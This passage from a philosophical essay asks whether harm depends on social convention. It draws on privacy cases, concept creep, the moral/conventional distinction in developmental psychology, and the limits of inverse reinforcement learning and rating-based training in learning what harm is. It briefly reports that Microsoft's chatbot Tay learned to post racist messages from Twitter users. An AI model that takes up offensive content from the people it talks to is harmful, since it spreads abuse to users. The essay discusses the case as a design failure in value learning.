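Baker's examples show that customs determine which acts humiliate people, but humiliation may be bad for people everywhere. In some nineteenth-century armies, an officer who ignored a challenge to a duel could lose his friends and his career. A modern office worker would probably laugh off the same challenge, but losing friends and work would be bad for the office worker too. This suggests that the convention of duelling caused the officer's loss without being part of what made that loss harmful.

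Misunderstandings support this reply. An American barman holds up two fingers to ask a British tourist whether he wants two beers, and the tourist thinks the barman has insulted him. He feels as humiliated as if the insult were real. He seems to suffer the same harm in either case, although only a real insult would wrong him.

Custom can also make degrading treatment feel like an honour. Baker mentions women in imperial China who learned to see being chosen as the emperor's concubine as an honour. Such a woman might have gained standing and felt no humiliation, but if she could not refuse or leave, she had still lost control of her life. Someone who thinks this harmed her can't explain the harm by distress or loss of standing.

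### The victim who never finds out

Suppose a man hides a camera in a changing room and photographs a stranger undressing. He looks at the picture once, then dies in a fire that destroys the camera. Nobody else sees the picture, and the woman's life continues as it would have done. She feels no humiliation and loses no standing, so if those were the only ways an invasion of privacy could harm her, he would not have harmed her.

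One can accept this and say that he wronged her without harming her. Anyone who thinks that only experiences make a life go better or worse should agree. McLeod and colleagues should agree too, because the photograph doesn't damage her ability to meet her needs. The conclusion isn't absurd, but the harm principle becomes harder to use as a justification for punishing him.

Feinberg thought people could be harmed without knowing it, for example by a slander they never hear about. Thomas Nagel made a related argument in his essay "Death" (1970). He thought the natural view was that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is bad for us, rather than that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes us unhappy. But this unhappiness might equally be a reaction to having been wronged, so the argument doesn't show that the betrayal also harmed us.

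The philosopher Stanley Benn objected that secret watching deceives people about their own situation. The woman decides how to behave believing she is alone, and the man has made that belief false. Baker agrees, and adds that secrecy may spare her feelings while making the wrong worse. But elsewhere Baker describes the harm in such cases as psychological distress, which would make this photograph harmless. He can avoid that result only because he also treats the loss of privacy as bad in itself.

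If the photograph does harm her, the best explanation may be that it frustrates her wish not to be seen undressed by strangers, even though she never finds out. Her upbringing probably gave her that wish, but she could have the same wish under a different custom. Suppose she lives in a community where everyone bathes naked together, but she always covers herself. The hidden camera seems to do her the same harm there. Now suppose a woman who grew up in that community and has never minded being seen visits London, where a man secretly photographs her undressed. He wrongs her, since he has no idea that she wouldn't mind, but it is hard to see how he harms her. In both cases, whether there is harm depends on what the woman wants, not on local custom.

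Not every frustrated wish is a harm. If a man hates having his elbows photographed, a tourist whose photo includes them has hardly harmed him. Perhaps custom determines which wishes count, in which case the harm depends constitutively on convention. Or perhaps wishes count when they matter enough to a person's life, as control over intimacy does for many people. The bathing example favours the second explanation, because local custom does not support the woman's wish.

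Suppose a clerk secretly insults his manager by making an obscene gesture behind his back in an empty corridor. The manager may want his staff to respect him, but the clerk already despised him before making the gesture. The gesture adds only its conventional meaning, which does not seem enough to harm the manager.

### Concept creep

Ideas about which acts are harmful also change over time. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, argued in 2016 that psychologists had been applying their concepts of harm to more and more things, a trend he called concept creep. *The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) describes how he traced changes that psychologists and researchers in related fields had made to their working definitions of six concepts.

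| Concept | Earlier use | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Physical maltreatment | Emotional maltreatment and neglect |
| Addiction | Dependence on substances | Gambling, gaming, shopping and sex |
| Bullying | Repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child | Workplace and online bullying; single or unintended acts |
| Mental disorder | Fewer kinds of disorder, often with stricter criteria | New kinds, such as eating disorders, and milder forms of some existing ones |
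| Prejudice | Open bigotry | Subtle and unconscious bias |
| Trauma | Physical injury | Psychological injury, including from fairly ordinary events |

Haslam distinguished horizontal creep, in which a concept comes to cover new kinds of things, from vertical creep, in which it comes to cover milder ones. For example, the concept of bullying expands horizontally when people apply it to workplace aggression, and vertically when they no longer require the behavior to be repeated.

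Later researchers tested his claims on large collections of text. Haslam and McGrath report a study of more than 800,000 abstracts from psychology journals, in which several of the concepts broadened, especially between the 1980s and the 1990s. The word "trauma" came to appear more often near "psychological" and "sexual" and less often near "physical".

In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) describe one way to measure a term's breadth. They take up to 50 sentences containing the term from each five-year period and use a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate 1 minus the cosine similarity for each pair of vectors and average the results. A higher average means people use the term in more varied contexts. The average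 doesn't measure whether those contexts involve more or less harm.

The evidence for vertical creep is mixed. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, expected the words near "anxiety" and "depression" to become milder between 1970 and 2018. They scored each nearby word by how unpleasant and how emotionally intense people found it. The average score rose for both terms, in psychology abstracts and in general American texts. In the abstracts, the rise was partly due to words such as "symptom" becoming more common. The rise counts against the prediction but doesn't rule out vertical creep, because people who describe ordinary sadness as an illness will also use more clinical words.

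*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews a more direct test, which combined studies that diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American psychiatric manual from 1980 to 2013. The criteria did not become looser in general, but they did for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two views of the broader trend. One, common on the political left, is that societies are noticing harms they used to ignore. The other, common on the right, is that people are becoming over-sensitive. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, think there is some truth in both. They think people have become better at recognising mental illness, but may also have become more likely to see it in people who don't have it.

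The other concepts probably contain the same mixture. Neglect damaged children before psychologists called it abuse, so including it may reflect new knowledge of an old harm, or new attention to it. But psychologists had to decide whether to call a single act of aggression bullying, because no discovery about children could settle the question. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* notes that Haslam also described a change that made the victim's perception decisive for bullying. On that definition, someone who repeatedly misread a colleague's friendly gestures could count as a victim of bullying, though their distress was real under the old definition too.

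Broader concepts may also cause some of the suffering they describe. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* discusses the hypothesis that interpreting bad experiences as signs of mental illness makes them more distressing. If so, some of the harm would depend causally on convention, because shared ways of describing distress would add to it. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* cites research in which people with broader concepts of mental disorder were more likely to report mental health problems of their own. This fits the hypothesis but can't establish it, because the research surveyed people only once, and having such problems might equally lead someone to adopt a broader concept.

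## How people tell harm from breach of custom: the psychological evidence

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked children whether it would still be wrong to hit someone at a school with no rule against hitting, and whether it would still be wrong to wear pyjamas to a school that allowed them. By the age of four, most children say that the hitting would still be wrong but the pyjamas would not. If people in every society answered the same way, it would suggest that nobody thinks of hitting as merely a breach of custom.

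### Turiel's questions

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the method to challenge his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that for children under about six, "wrong" means little more than "likely to be punished". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the procedure. A researcher tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, for instance by pushing a schoolmate off a swing, and then asks:

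1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

Turiel classes a child's judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the rules are, and as conventional if the child thinks it is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Children usually cite harm, unfairness or rights to explain their moral judgements, and custom, order or punishment to explain their conventional ones.

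MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* quotes a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy at her preschool hit another boy too hard. She knew of a rule against it, but said it would be wrong even without the rule, because the other boy "could get hurt and start to cry".

Turiel and his colleagues repeatedly found the same pattern over the next decade. Children treated hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things as moral matters, and chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name as conventional ones. Later researchers found the pattern in several countries and in autistic children. Kohlberg was wrong to think that young children have only one idea of wrongness.

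Turiel thought that children work out for themselves that hitting is wrong. A child sees the victim's pain, remembers how pain feels, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that it would be better if the victim were unhurt. This objection concerns only the step from harm to duty, and the child still needs no rule to see that the victim is hurt.

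Stories about hitting usually describe something more serious than stories about pyjamas, so children may have been responding to how serious the act was. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that when the two kinds of story were equally serious, children did not tell them apart. This would be a major problem for Turiel's view if other researchers confirmed it.

### Rules that come from God

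Asking whether a teacher could permit an act is a weak test for children who believe in a much higher authority. For *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality* (1993), Nucci and Turiel therefore asked religious children in the United States about God. They questioned 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other religious rules, and later asked 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children similar questions. They also asked 64 Calvinist children whether God's command could make a harmful act right.

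The children generally thought that moral rules applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on God's word. They did not think this of the other religious rules. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997) reports that most of 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents also thought typical moral rules were general and did not depend on God's word.

The children also thought that religious authorities could not change some of the non-moral rules. These rules looked moral on Turiel's second question and conventional on his third. The two results are compatible, because a rule can bind only the members of one faith even if no one can repeal it. The two questions therefore don't always measure the same thing.

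Mordecai Nisan got a less favourable result from children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) report in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that every breach he asked about, including mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name, produced most of the moral pattern of answers.

### The widow who eats fish

The best-known challenge from another culture came from India. For *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The interviews used 39 stories, including ones about a man who kicks a sleeping dog, an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who eats fish two or three times a week.

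Both groups thought kicking the dog was morally wrong. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the haircut or the fish, but the Indians thought both were serious wrongs, and not just by local standards. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of social convention.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians and Americans disagreed about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken so soon after the death. They also believed that fish stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. An American who believed all this would probably condemn both meals too.

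The reply explains the cases of the son and the widow well. It also implies that custom plays some part in the harm, since the husband's spirit is offended only because widows are supposed to stay chaste. But custom may be only a cause of that harm, as it seemed to be with humiliation.

It is harder to know whether the belief that an act harms someone led to the rule against it. People who grow up with a taboo may instead come to believe in a victim because a victim would explain the taboo. Turiel's reply is strongest if the belief came first, and interviews with people who already hold both the belief and the rule can't establish that.

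Turiel and his colleagues also noticed that Shweder's American participants gave fewer conventional answers than Americans usually do, so the wording of the questions may have discouraged such answers in both places.

### Offensive acts without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to rule out hidden victims by describing acts that were offensive but private and harmless, and then asking whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and the wealthier Porto Alegre. In each city they questioned 30 richer and 30 poorer adults, and the same numbers of children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were university students. The adults heard about:

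- a woman who cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom
- a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week
- a family that cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it
- a brother and sister who secretly kiss each other passionately
- a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it

To find out whether people thought an act was wrong everywhere, the interviewers described one country where people often did it and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were all right. The table shows the average percentage of the five stories for which adults gave each answer.

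| Adults | Someone is or might be harmed | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, counting only acts the participant called harmless but upsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, richer | 41 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 35 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, richer | 28 | 14 | 10 |

Many people condemned acts they had just called harmless, so Turiel seems to have been wrong that people treat only harm, injustice and violations of rights as moral matters. Class affected people's answers much more than country did, as Haidt later emphasised. The poorer children in Recife hardly used the idea of convention. All of them thought it was wrong everywhere to push a child off a swing, and 87 per cent said the same about not wearing a school uniform, even though the interviewers had first explained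 that customs can differ.

But the groups hardly differed about *harm*. The differences in the first column are not statistically significant. Much of the harm people mentioned was to the person who did the act, such as guilt or food poisoning, and they named anyone else as a victim in only 13 per cent of cases. A poor adult in Recife and a student in Philadelphia might disagree about whether it is wrong to eat the dog, yet agree that it hurts nobody. This suggests that these groups have very different ideas of wrongness but much the same idea of harm.

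The question about foreign countries has its own weakness. Only half of the students in Recife said that a foreign custom of pushing children off swings would be bad. They almost certainly knew that falling off a swing hurts children in other countries too, so some of them were probably reluctant to criticise foreigners.

Turiel's supporters also object that Haidt and colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, not whether an authority could make the acts acceptable. Turiel's supporters don't think the answer distinguishes moral wrongs from conventional ones, since people punish both. In 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues published studies that used Turiel's questions and also asked about harm. Their participants still treated many acts they called harmless as moral wrongs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

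### Victims that people perceive

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein doubt that people really see such acts as harmless. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), they argue that people condemn an act when it seems to fit a template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. In what they call the dyadic loop, perceiving harm makes an act seem immoral, and condemning an act makes people perceive harm in it.

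*Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that supports the theory, mentions a Southern Baptist preacher who wrote to thank its authors. He said they had understood that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it was harmful.

In a 2014 study by Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward, participants who had to answer quickly saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs than other participants did. This suggests that they weren't condemning the acts first and then carefully inventing victims to justify themselves. But their first impressions may not have been their considered views. Haidt's participants had time to think, and most of them named no other victim.

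A critical article from SPSP accuses Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch" in which "harm" sometimes means only suffering and sometimes also covers damage to groups, institutions and even spiritual things. Under the broad definition, almost anyone who condemns an act can count as perceiving harm, so the theory becomes very hard to test. The preacher's letter could be evidence for either version. If his congregation thinks gay marriage makes children's lives worse, that is a factual belief that researchers can check. If they mean only that it damages the institution of marriage, they may be using "harm" to mean breaking the rule.

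Even on the narrow definition, the loop makes perceived harm a poor guide to which harms are natural. Suppose a child learns from her neighbours to condemn eating dogs. If Schein and Gray are right, she will start to see a victim when someone eats one, so local custom will have changed where she sees harm.

### Spitting in a glass

Shaun Nichols proposed in 2002 that people treat a rule as more than conventional when breaking it arouses strong feelings, whether or not the breach does harm. In one of the stories he gave participants, a dinner guest spits in his water before drinking it. Participants tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had said it was allowed.

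Nichols hadn't asked whether Bill harmed anyone. When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment and asked, 71 per cent of participants said that Bill's behaviour had a bad effect on the other guests. These participants were more likely than the others to say that the hosts' permission made no difference.

Evidence from psychopaths, who feel little guilt or distress at other people's suffering, is also weaker than it once seemed. In 1995 James Blair found that ten psychopathic prisoners treated moral and conventional breaches alike, while ten other prisoners distinguished them. But a 2012 study of 109 offenders by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found no link between overall psychopathy and the ability to tell the two apart, so people may need very little emotion to recognize harm.

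In 2014 Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin distinguished acts that are harmful in themselves from acts that are harmful only because of existing norms. Torturing a puppy would harm it even if everyone approved, but wearing pyjamas to work upsets colleagues only because they expect ordinary clothes. To tell the difference, people have to imagine a society in which nobody minds pyjamas. Participants who did badly on a test of whether they stop to check their first answer were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in that society.

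Royzman and his colleagues suggested that this might explain the class differences Haidt found, because poverty can impair reasoning. They didn't compare richer and poorer people, so this is speculation. It also doesn't explain why so many of Haidt's participants condemned acts after saying that nobody was harmed.

### Conventions as reference points

If Bill's spitting bothers the other guests, then good manners protect people from something, and moral rules and conventions may differ less than Turiel thought. Dubreuil (2011) argues for this view in *Moraliser les conventions* and rejects the idea that the two are different kinds of rule. He argues that conventions depend on social context because the context shapes what people expect, sets the baseline against which they measure gains and losses, and helps observers judge whether someone has been harmed and how seriously.

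The idea that people judge outcomes from a reference point is familiar from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They found that people respond to gains and losses rather than to total wealth, and that losses generally affect them more than equal gains. Suppose two firms each give their staff a Christmas bonus of £1,000. One firm has always paid £1,500 and the other has never paid a bonus. If a pound lost counts twice as much as a pound gained, the bonuses feel like this:

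- at the first firm, a loss of £500, with a weight of −1,000
- at the second firm, a gain of £1,000, with a weight of +1,000

An observer who knew only that everyone had received £1,000 could not tell that half of them were disappointed.

The same thing happens without money. In some offices, people shake hands with every colleague each morning. If a man there shakes everyone's hand except Claire's, a visitor who doesn't know the custom might notice nothing, but anyone who does will see that he has snubbed her and guess that she is hurt.

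This offers a simple explanation of Turiel's results. A child who is told that the school allows pyjamas concludes that nobody there will mind them, but being told that the school allows hitting gives the child no reason to think a punch hurts less. The child can judge both cases by one principle, that it is wrong to hurt people. The explanation works less well for private acts. Nobody expects anything of the family that eats its dog in private, so the family causes nobody a loss, yet most of the poorer adults in Philadelphia thought that eating the dog was wrong everywhere.

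Dubreuil's argument leaves open whether the custom of shaking hands only causes the harm to Claire or is part of what makes it a harm. If she doesn't care about the handshake, it is hard to believe that going without it harms her, just as it was hard to believe that the missing tip did any harm in the case of the Danish student.

### The whipped sailor

The studies in India and Brazil tested whether people moralise harmless acts. Kelly and colleagues instead asked whether people always treat harmful acts as moral wrongs. They complained that earlier researchers had asked only about the kinds of harm children do in a playground, even when questioning imprisoned murderers. So in an online survey they asked 1,635 adults about a wider range of harms.

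In one scenario, a ship's officer finds a sailor drunk when he should be on watch, and gives him five lashes once he is sober. Participants judged two versions, one set on a cargo ship 300 years ago, when whipping was common and lawful, and the other on an American ship in 2004. Many accepted the whipping in the older setting but not in the modern one.

Other scenarios kept the act the same but varied whether an authority allowed or prohibited it. In one, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In another, a sergeant roughs up trainee commandos during a mock interrogation, leaving some with injuries that last a week or more.

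| Harmful act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Eleven per cent of participants said slavery was acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7 per cent for the American South. That difference is statistically significant but small. In four of the six scenarios in the table, most participants rejected the act even when an authority allowed it. The results refute the claim that people *always* judge harmful acts without regard to rules, but they are compatible with a strong tendency to do so.

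*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies that several of these victims had done something wrong. The sailor was drunk on duty and the pupil had been hitting children. Turiel's victims were innocent, and even older children accept that hitting someone can be all right in self-defence. This is a fair criticism of the whipping, spanking and prisoner scenarios, but it doesn't apply to the trainees.

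In *The Morality of Harm* (2009), Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza repeated a modified version of the study and asked participants to explain their answers. They concluded that people treat a harmful act as wrong regardless of authority if they also see it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. This improves on Turiel's original claim, because some acts that hurt people, such as dentistry, are not wrong. It also fits Feinberg's distinction between setbacks and wrongs, and suggests how the rules of the time may have affected participants' answers. A participant might think that a sailor who signed on in 1704 knew he could be whipped for drunkenness, and that the punishment was therefore fair. Convention would then affect whether the officer wronged him, but not whether the whipping harmed him.

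In a 2015 study, Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues extended this research beyond internet users to seven societies, most of them small communities. People judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. But they may care less about distant victims without believing that those victims were hurt any less.

### What people's answers can establish

Kelly and colleagues asked whether it was "OK" for the officer to whip the sailor, not whether the whipping harmed him. Most research on Turiel's distinction likewise measures what people think is wrong, so we have to infer what they think is harmful from the reasons they give.

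If harm were a moralised concept, as Raz thought, people would have to decide what someone was entitled to before they could call anything a harm. The girl at the preschool seems to have reasoned in the opposite direction, from the boy's pain to the wrongness of hitting him. We can still fairly safely treat her answer as evidence about the ordinary concept of harm, and an account on which a bruise is a harm only if a rule makes it one would have to explain that evidence away. Critics of the experiment with the receptionist's pens argued that norms can influence what people call a cause without being part of the concept of causation, and the same may be true of harm.

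Answers like hers can't show that people are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that psychologists in this field sometimes show that a judgement is a moral one and then write as if they had shown it to be true. In the 1940s many people thought smoking was harmless, and a survey would have recorded their opinion accurately even though smoking was damaging smokers' lungs. Similarly, if every adult in Bhubaneswar believes that a widow's meal makes her husband's spirit suffer, their agreement doesn't establish that it does.

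Turiel's method also has trouble separating the two ways harm might depend on convention. When a child imagines a school that allows pyjamas, she probably imagines that nobody there is upset by them. If she then says wearing them would be fine, she may think the rule made wearing them wrong, or only that it made people upset. To find out which, a researcher could tell her about a new pupil from a stricter school who is still just as upset by pyjamas, even though everyone else at the new school wears them.

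## Whether a value learner's data can fix what harm is

A sociologist could establish that New Yorkers tip their waiters without deciding whether tipping is a good idea. She would count how many customers leave a tip, and ask waiters and customers what they expect of each other. Every clause of Lewis's definition concerns what people do, expect, want or know, so a convention in his sense is a natural fact. Bicchieri's social norms are natural facts too, because a norm exists partly because people believe that others think they ought to follow it, and that belief is a psychological fact.

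Convention could therefore be part of what makes something harmful, even if harm rests entirely on natural facts. If a customer harms a New York waiter by leaving no tip, that is because of the waiter's income, the waiter's expectations and the local custom. The sociologist could study all three, and an AI system that learns from data could in principle learn about them too. Learning how they combine is harder. The sociologist might also find that masters in some trade beat their apprentices, but she couldn't learn from her survey that this custom, unlike tipping, makes no difference to whether anyone is harmed.

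### Learning from behaviour, ratings and text

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and searches for a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early method, from 2000, which looked for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour scored higher than every alternative by a clear margin. A common later method allows for mistakes by assuming that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the action's value. If one action is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 1, a person picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

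Training on ratings uses similar mathematics. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a program gives each answer a score. A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including court judgments, medical notes and complaints about neighbours. To predict these well, it has to learn a good deal about what people call harmful.

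These methods measure what people choose, approve of and write. Harm may differ from all three, since people choose cigarettes and may rate flattery highly.

### Pushing into traffic in two countries

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) gives the example of a driver entering a main road from a side street. In some places, the driver is supposed to wait for a gap, and people think it wrong to push into moving traffic. In others, pushing in can be acceptable because drivers on the main road expect it and make room.

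We can treat harm as a function of physical facts *b*, psychological facts *m* and local conventions *c*:

*H* = *f*(*b*, *m*, *c*)

To keep things simple, leave *m* out for now. Let *b* be 1 if a driver pushes in and 0 if he waits, and let *c* be 1 where drivers expect to make room and 0 where they don't. Suppose that

*H* = α*b* + β*bc*

Here α is the harm of pushing in where nobody expects it, and β is the difference the convention makes. The table shows the harm of pushing in under each of three hypotheses.

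| Hypothesis | First country (*c* = 0) | Second country (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only where nobody expects it (α = 1, β = −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful everywhere (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless everywhere (α = 0, β = 0) | 0 | 0 |

If a system learns only from the first country, its data leave open whether pushing in is harmful everywhere or only where nobody expects it. Learning only from the second country leaves a similar gap, since pushing in might be harmless everywhere or only where people make room. More data from the same country won't help, because the convention never varies there. Data from a single society also provide no evidence that punching differs from pushing in, though data from a second society would soon provide some.

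Two countries usually differ in other ways, such as how fast people drive. Sweden came closer to a controlled experiment in 1967, when it switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right, with the same roads, cars and drivers.

Even data from many countries may not reveal whether harm depends on convention causally or constitutively. In reinforcement learning terms, the dependence is causal if the convention affects the transition probabilities, which describe what each action is likely to lead to. For example, pushing into traffic leads to more crashes where nobody makes room. The dependence is constitutive if the convention is an input to the reward function, so that the same outcome gets a different score under a different custom. To tell the two apart, a system needs cases in which the custom varies but the person's situation and state of mind do not. The Danish student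 who waits tables in New York without expecting tips is one, but such cases are rare because most people expect what is customary.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the training environments differ enough in their transition probabilities, what a system learns will carry over to new environments, even if the data don't fully identify the reward function. This is a good reason to train on many societies. But the proof concerns differences in what actions lead to, so such training should help more with causal dependence than with constitutive dependence.

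### Behaviour that fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem with learning from behaviour. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). A planner and reward function together fit the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that every possible reward function fits π when paired with a suitable planner, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

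Suppose a man always pulls his hand away from fire. All of these pairs fit:

| Value of being burned | Planner | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Chooses the best option | Pulls his hand away |
| +1 | Chooses the worst option | Pulls his hand away |
| 0 | Pulls his hand away whatever the values are | Pulls his hand away |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the man's whole policy, so watching him for longer would not help. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot does on the man's behalf, some reward function that fits his behaviour makes the robot's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

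It is hard to justify using simplicity to rule out the absurd explanation that the man loves being burned and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of values and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the values and the planner makes that program only slightly longer, so the absurd pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

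They also conjecture that the sensible account of a real human is much more complicated than some absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Even if it is false, simplicity still wouldn't single out the sensible account, because the argument about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

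In a more lifelike example, Alice has a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he has a pair of tens, which is unlikely. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. Her values in the second case are the opposite of those in the first, and she could be rational in either.

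Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. That seems too strong, because what Alice wants is a psychological fact, and the theorem shows only that we can't infer it from her behaviour alone. They themselves suggest that we could find out by examining the procedure she follows, if we knew what its symbols stood for. A doctor who examines a burned hand also has evidence that doesn't come from the patient's choices, but still needs an assumption, such as Foot's that people need their hands, to conclude from the damaged tissue that the patient is worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

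The same problem affects any attempt to learn what interference is. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI system overrides people's values if it puts them in situations where they act badly by their own standards. This definition seems to cover manipulative advertising and forced brain surgery. But it has no natural default to compare the system's actions with, so failing to make people perfectly rational would also count as overriding their values.

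### Known rewards and new definitions

Most researchers still assume a particular planner, usually a nearly rational one. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, review what happens when that assumption is wrong. Work from 2022 showed that the inferred reward function is then almost always wrong too. In 2023, other researchers showed that in some settings a tiny error about how people plan can cause an almost unlimited error about what they value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses similar problems and reports that adding assumptions about the true reward function leaves its analysis largely unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method that always selects one reward function, but notes that this may not be the person's own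 if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. The system learns the connection directly, so nobody has to describe how people plan. They prove that, with enough data, this works as well as any method could, provided that people behave after training as they did in the examples. In simulated robotics tasks, the system inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

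The researchers knew the correct rewards in those tasks. To learn about harm in this way, a system would need cases that somebody had already labelled harmful or harmless, and the labels would reflect that person's view of harm. The proof also gives no guarantee for a society where people behave differently.

Such labels can be mistaken only if there is already a fact for them to match. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions: whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. The teapot is either there or not, even if nobody ever looks. But we already know everything relevant about the match, and can only decide what we mean by winning. The article argues that most methods for learning human values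 really define them, so designers should ask whether the definition is a good one. Questions about harm seem to be of both kinds. Whether a patient who can't speak is in pain is like the teapot question, while whether a $12 birthday present harms a child who expected a $15 one is more like the question about the match.

### Whether values follow from observations

Kim and colleagues object to any system that takes its values directly from what people do or say. They rely on a modern version of G. E. Moore's "naturalistic fallacy", according to which no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. An example of the fallacy is "Few people tell the truth, so it is ethical not to tell the truth." They think the designers of Microsoft's chatbot Tay made the same mistake. Tay learned to post racist messages from the Twitter users who talked to it.

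A designer could add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that most people cheat a little, and that people don't want all the values they observe in others. They prefer to "anchor" a system to values such as honesty, fairness and health, and use observation only to establish facts. In their traffic example, a system finds out whether local drivers accept pushing in. It then applies a principle that doesn't come from local opinion: a driver may act only on reasons that everyone could act on at once. Pushing in satisfies this principle where drivers expect it, because they already do it and the traffic still flows. In the model above, observation supplies *c* and the principle helps determine *f*. This is close to Ferreira's view that conventions fill in moral principles.

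Their objection is convincing against copying people's behaviour, but it doesn't show that harm isn't a natural fact. Naturalists about ethics can accept the logical point. "This glass contains water" doesn't follow logically from "this glass contains H₂O" without a premise connecting the two, yet water is H₂O. Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and Frank Jackson each tried to explain how something similar could be true of value.

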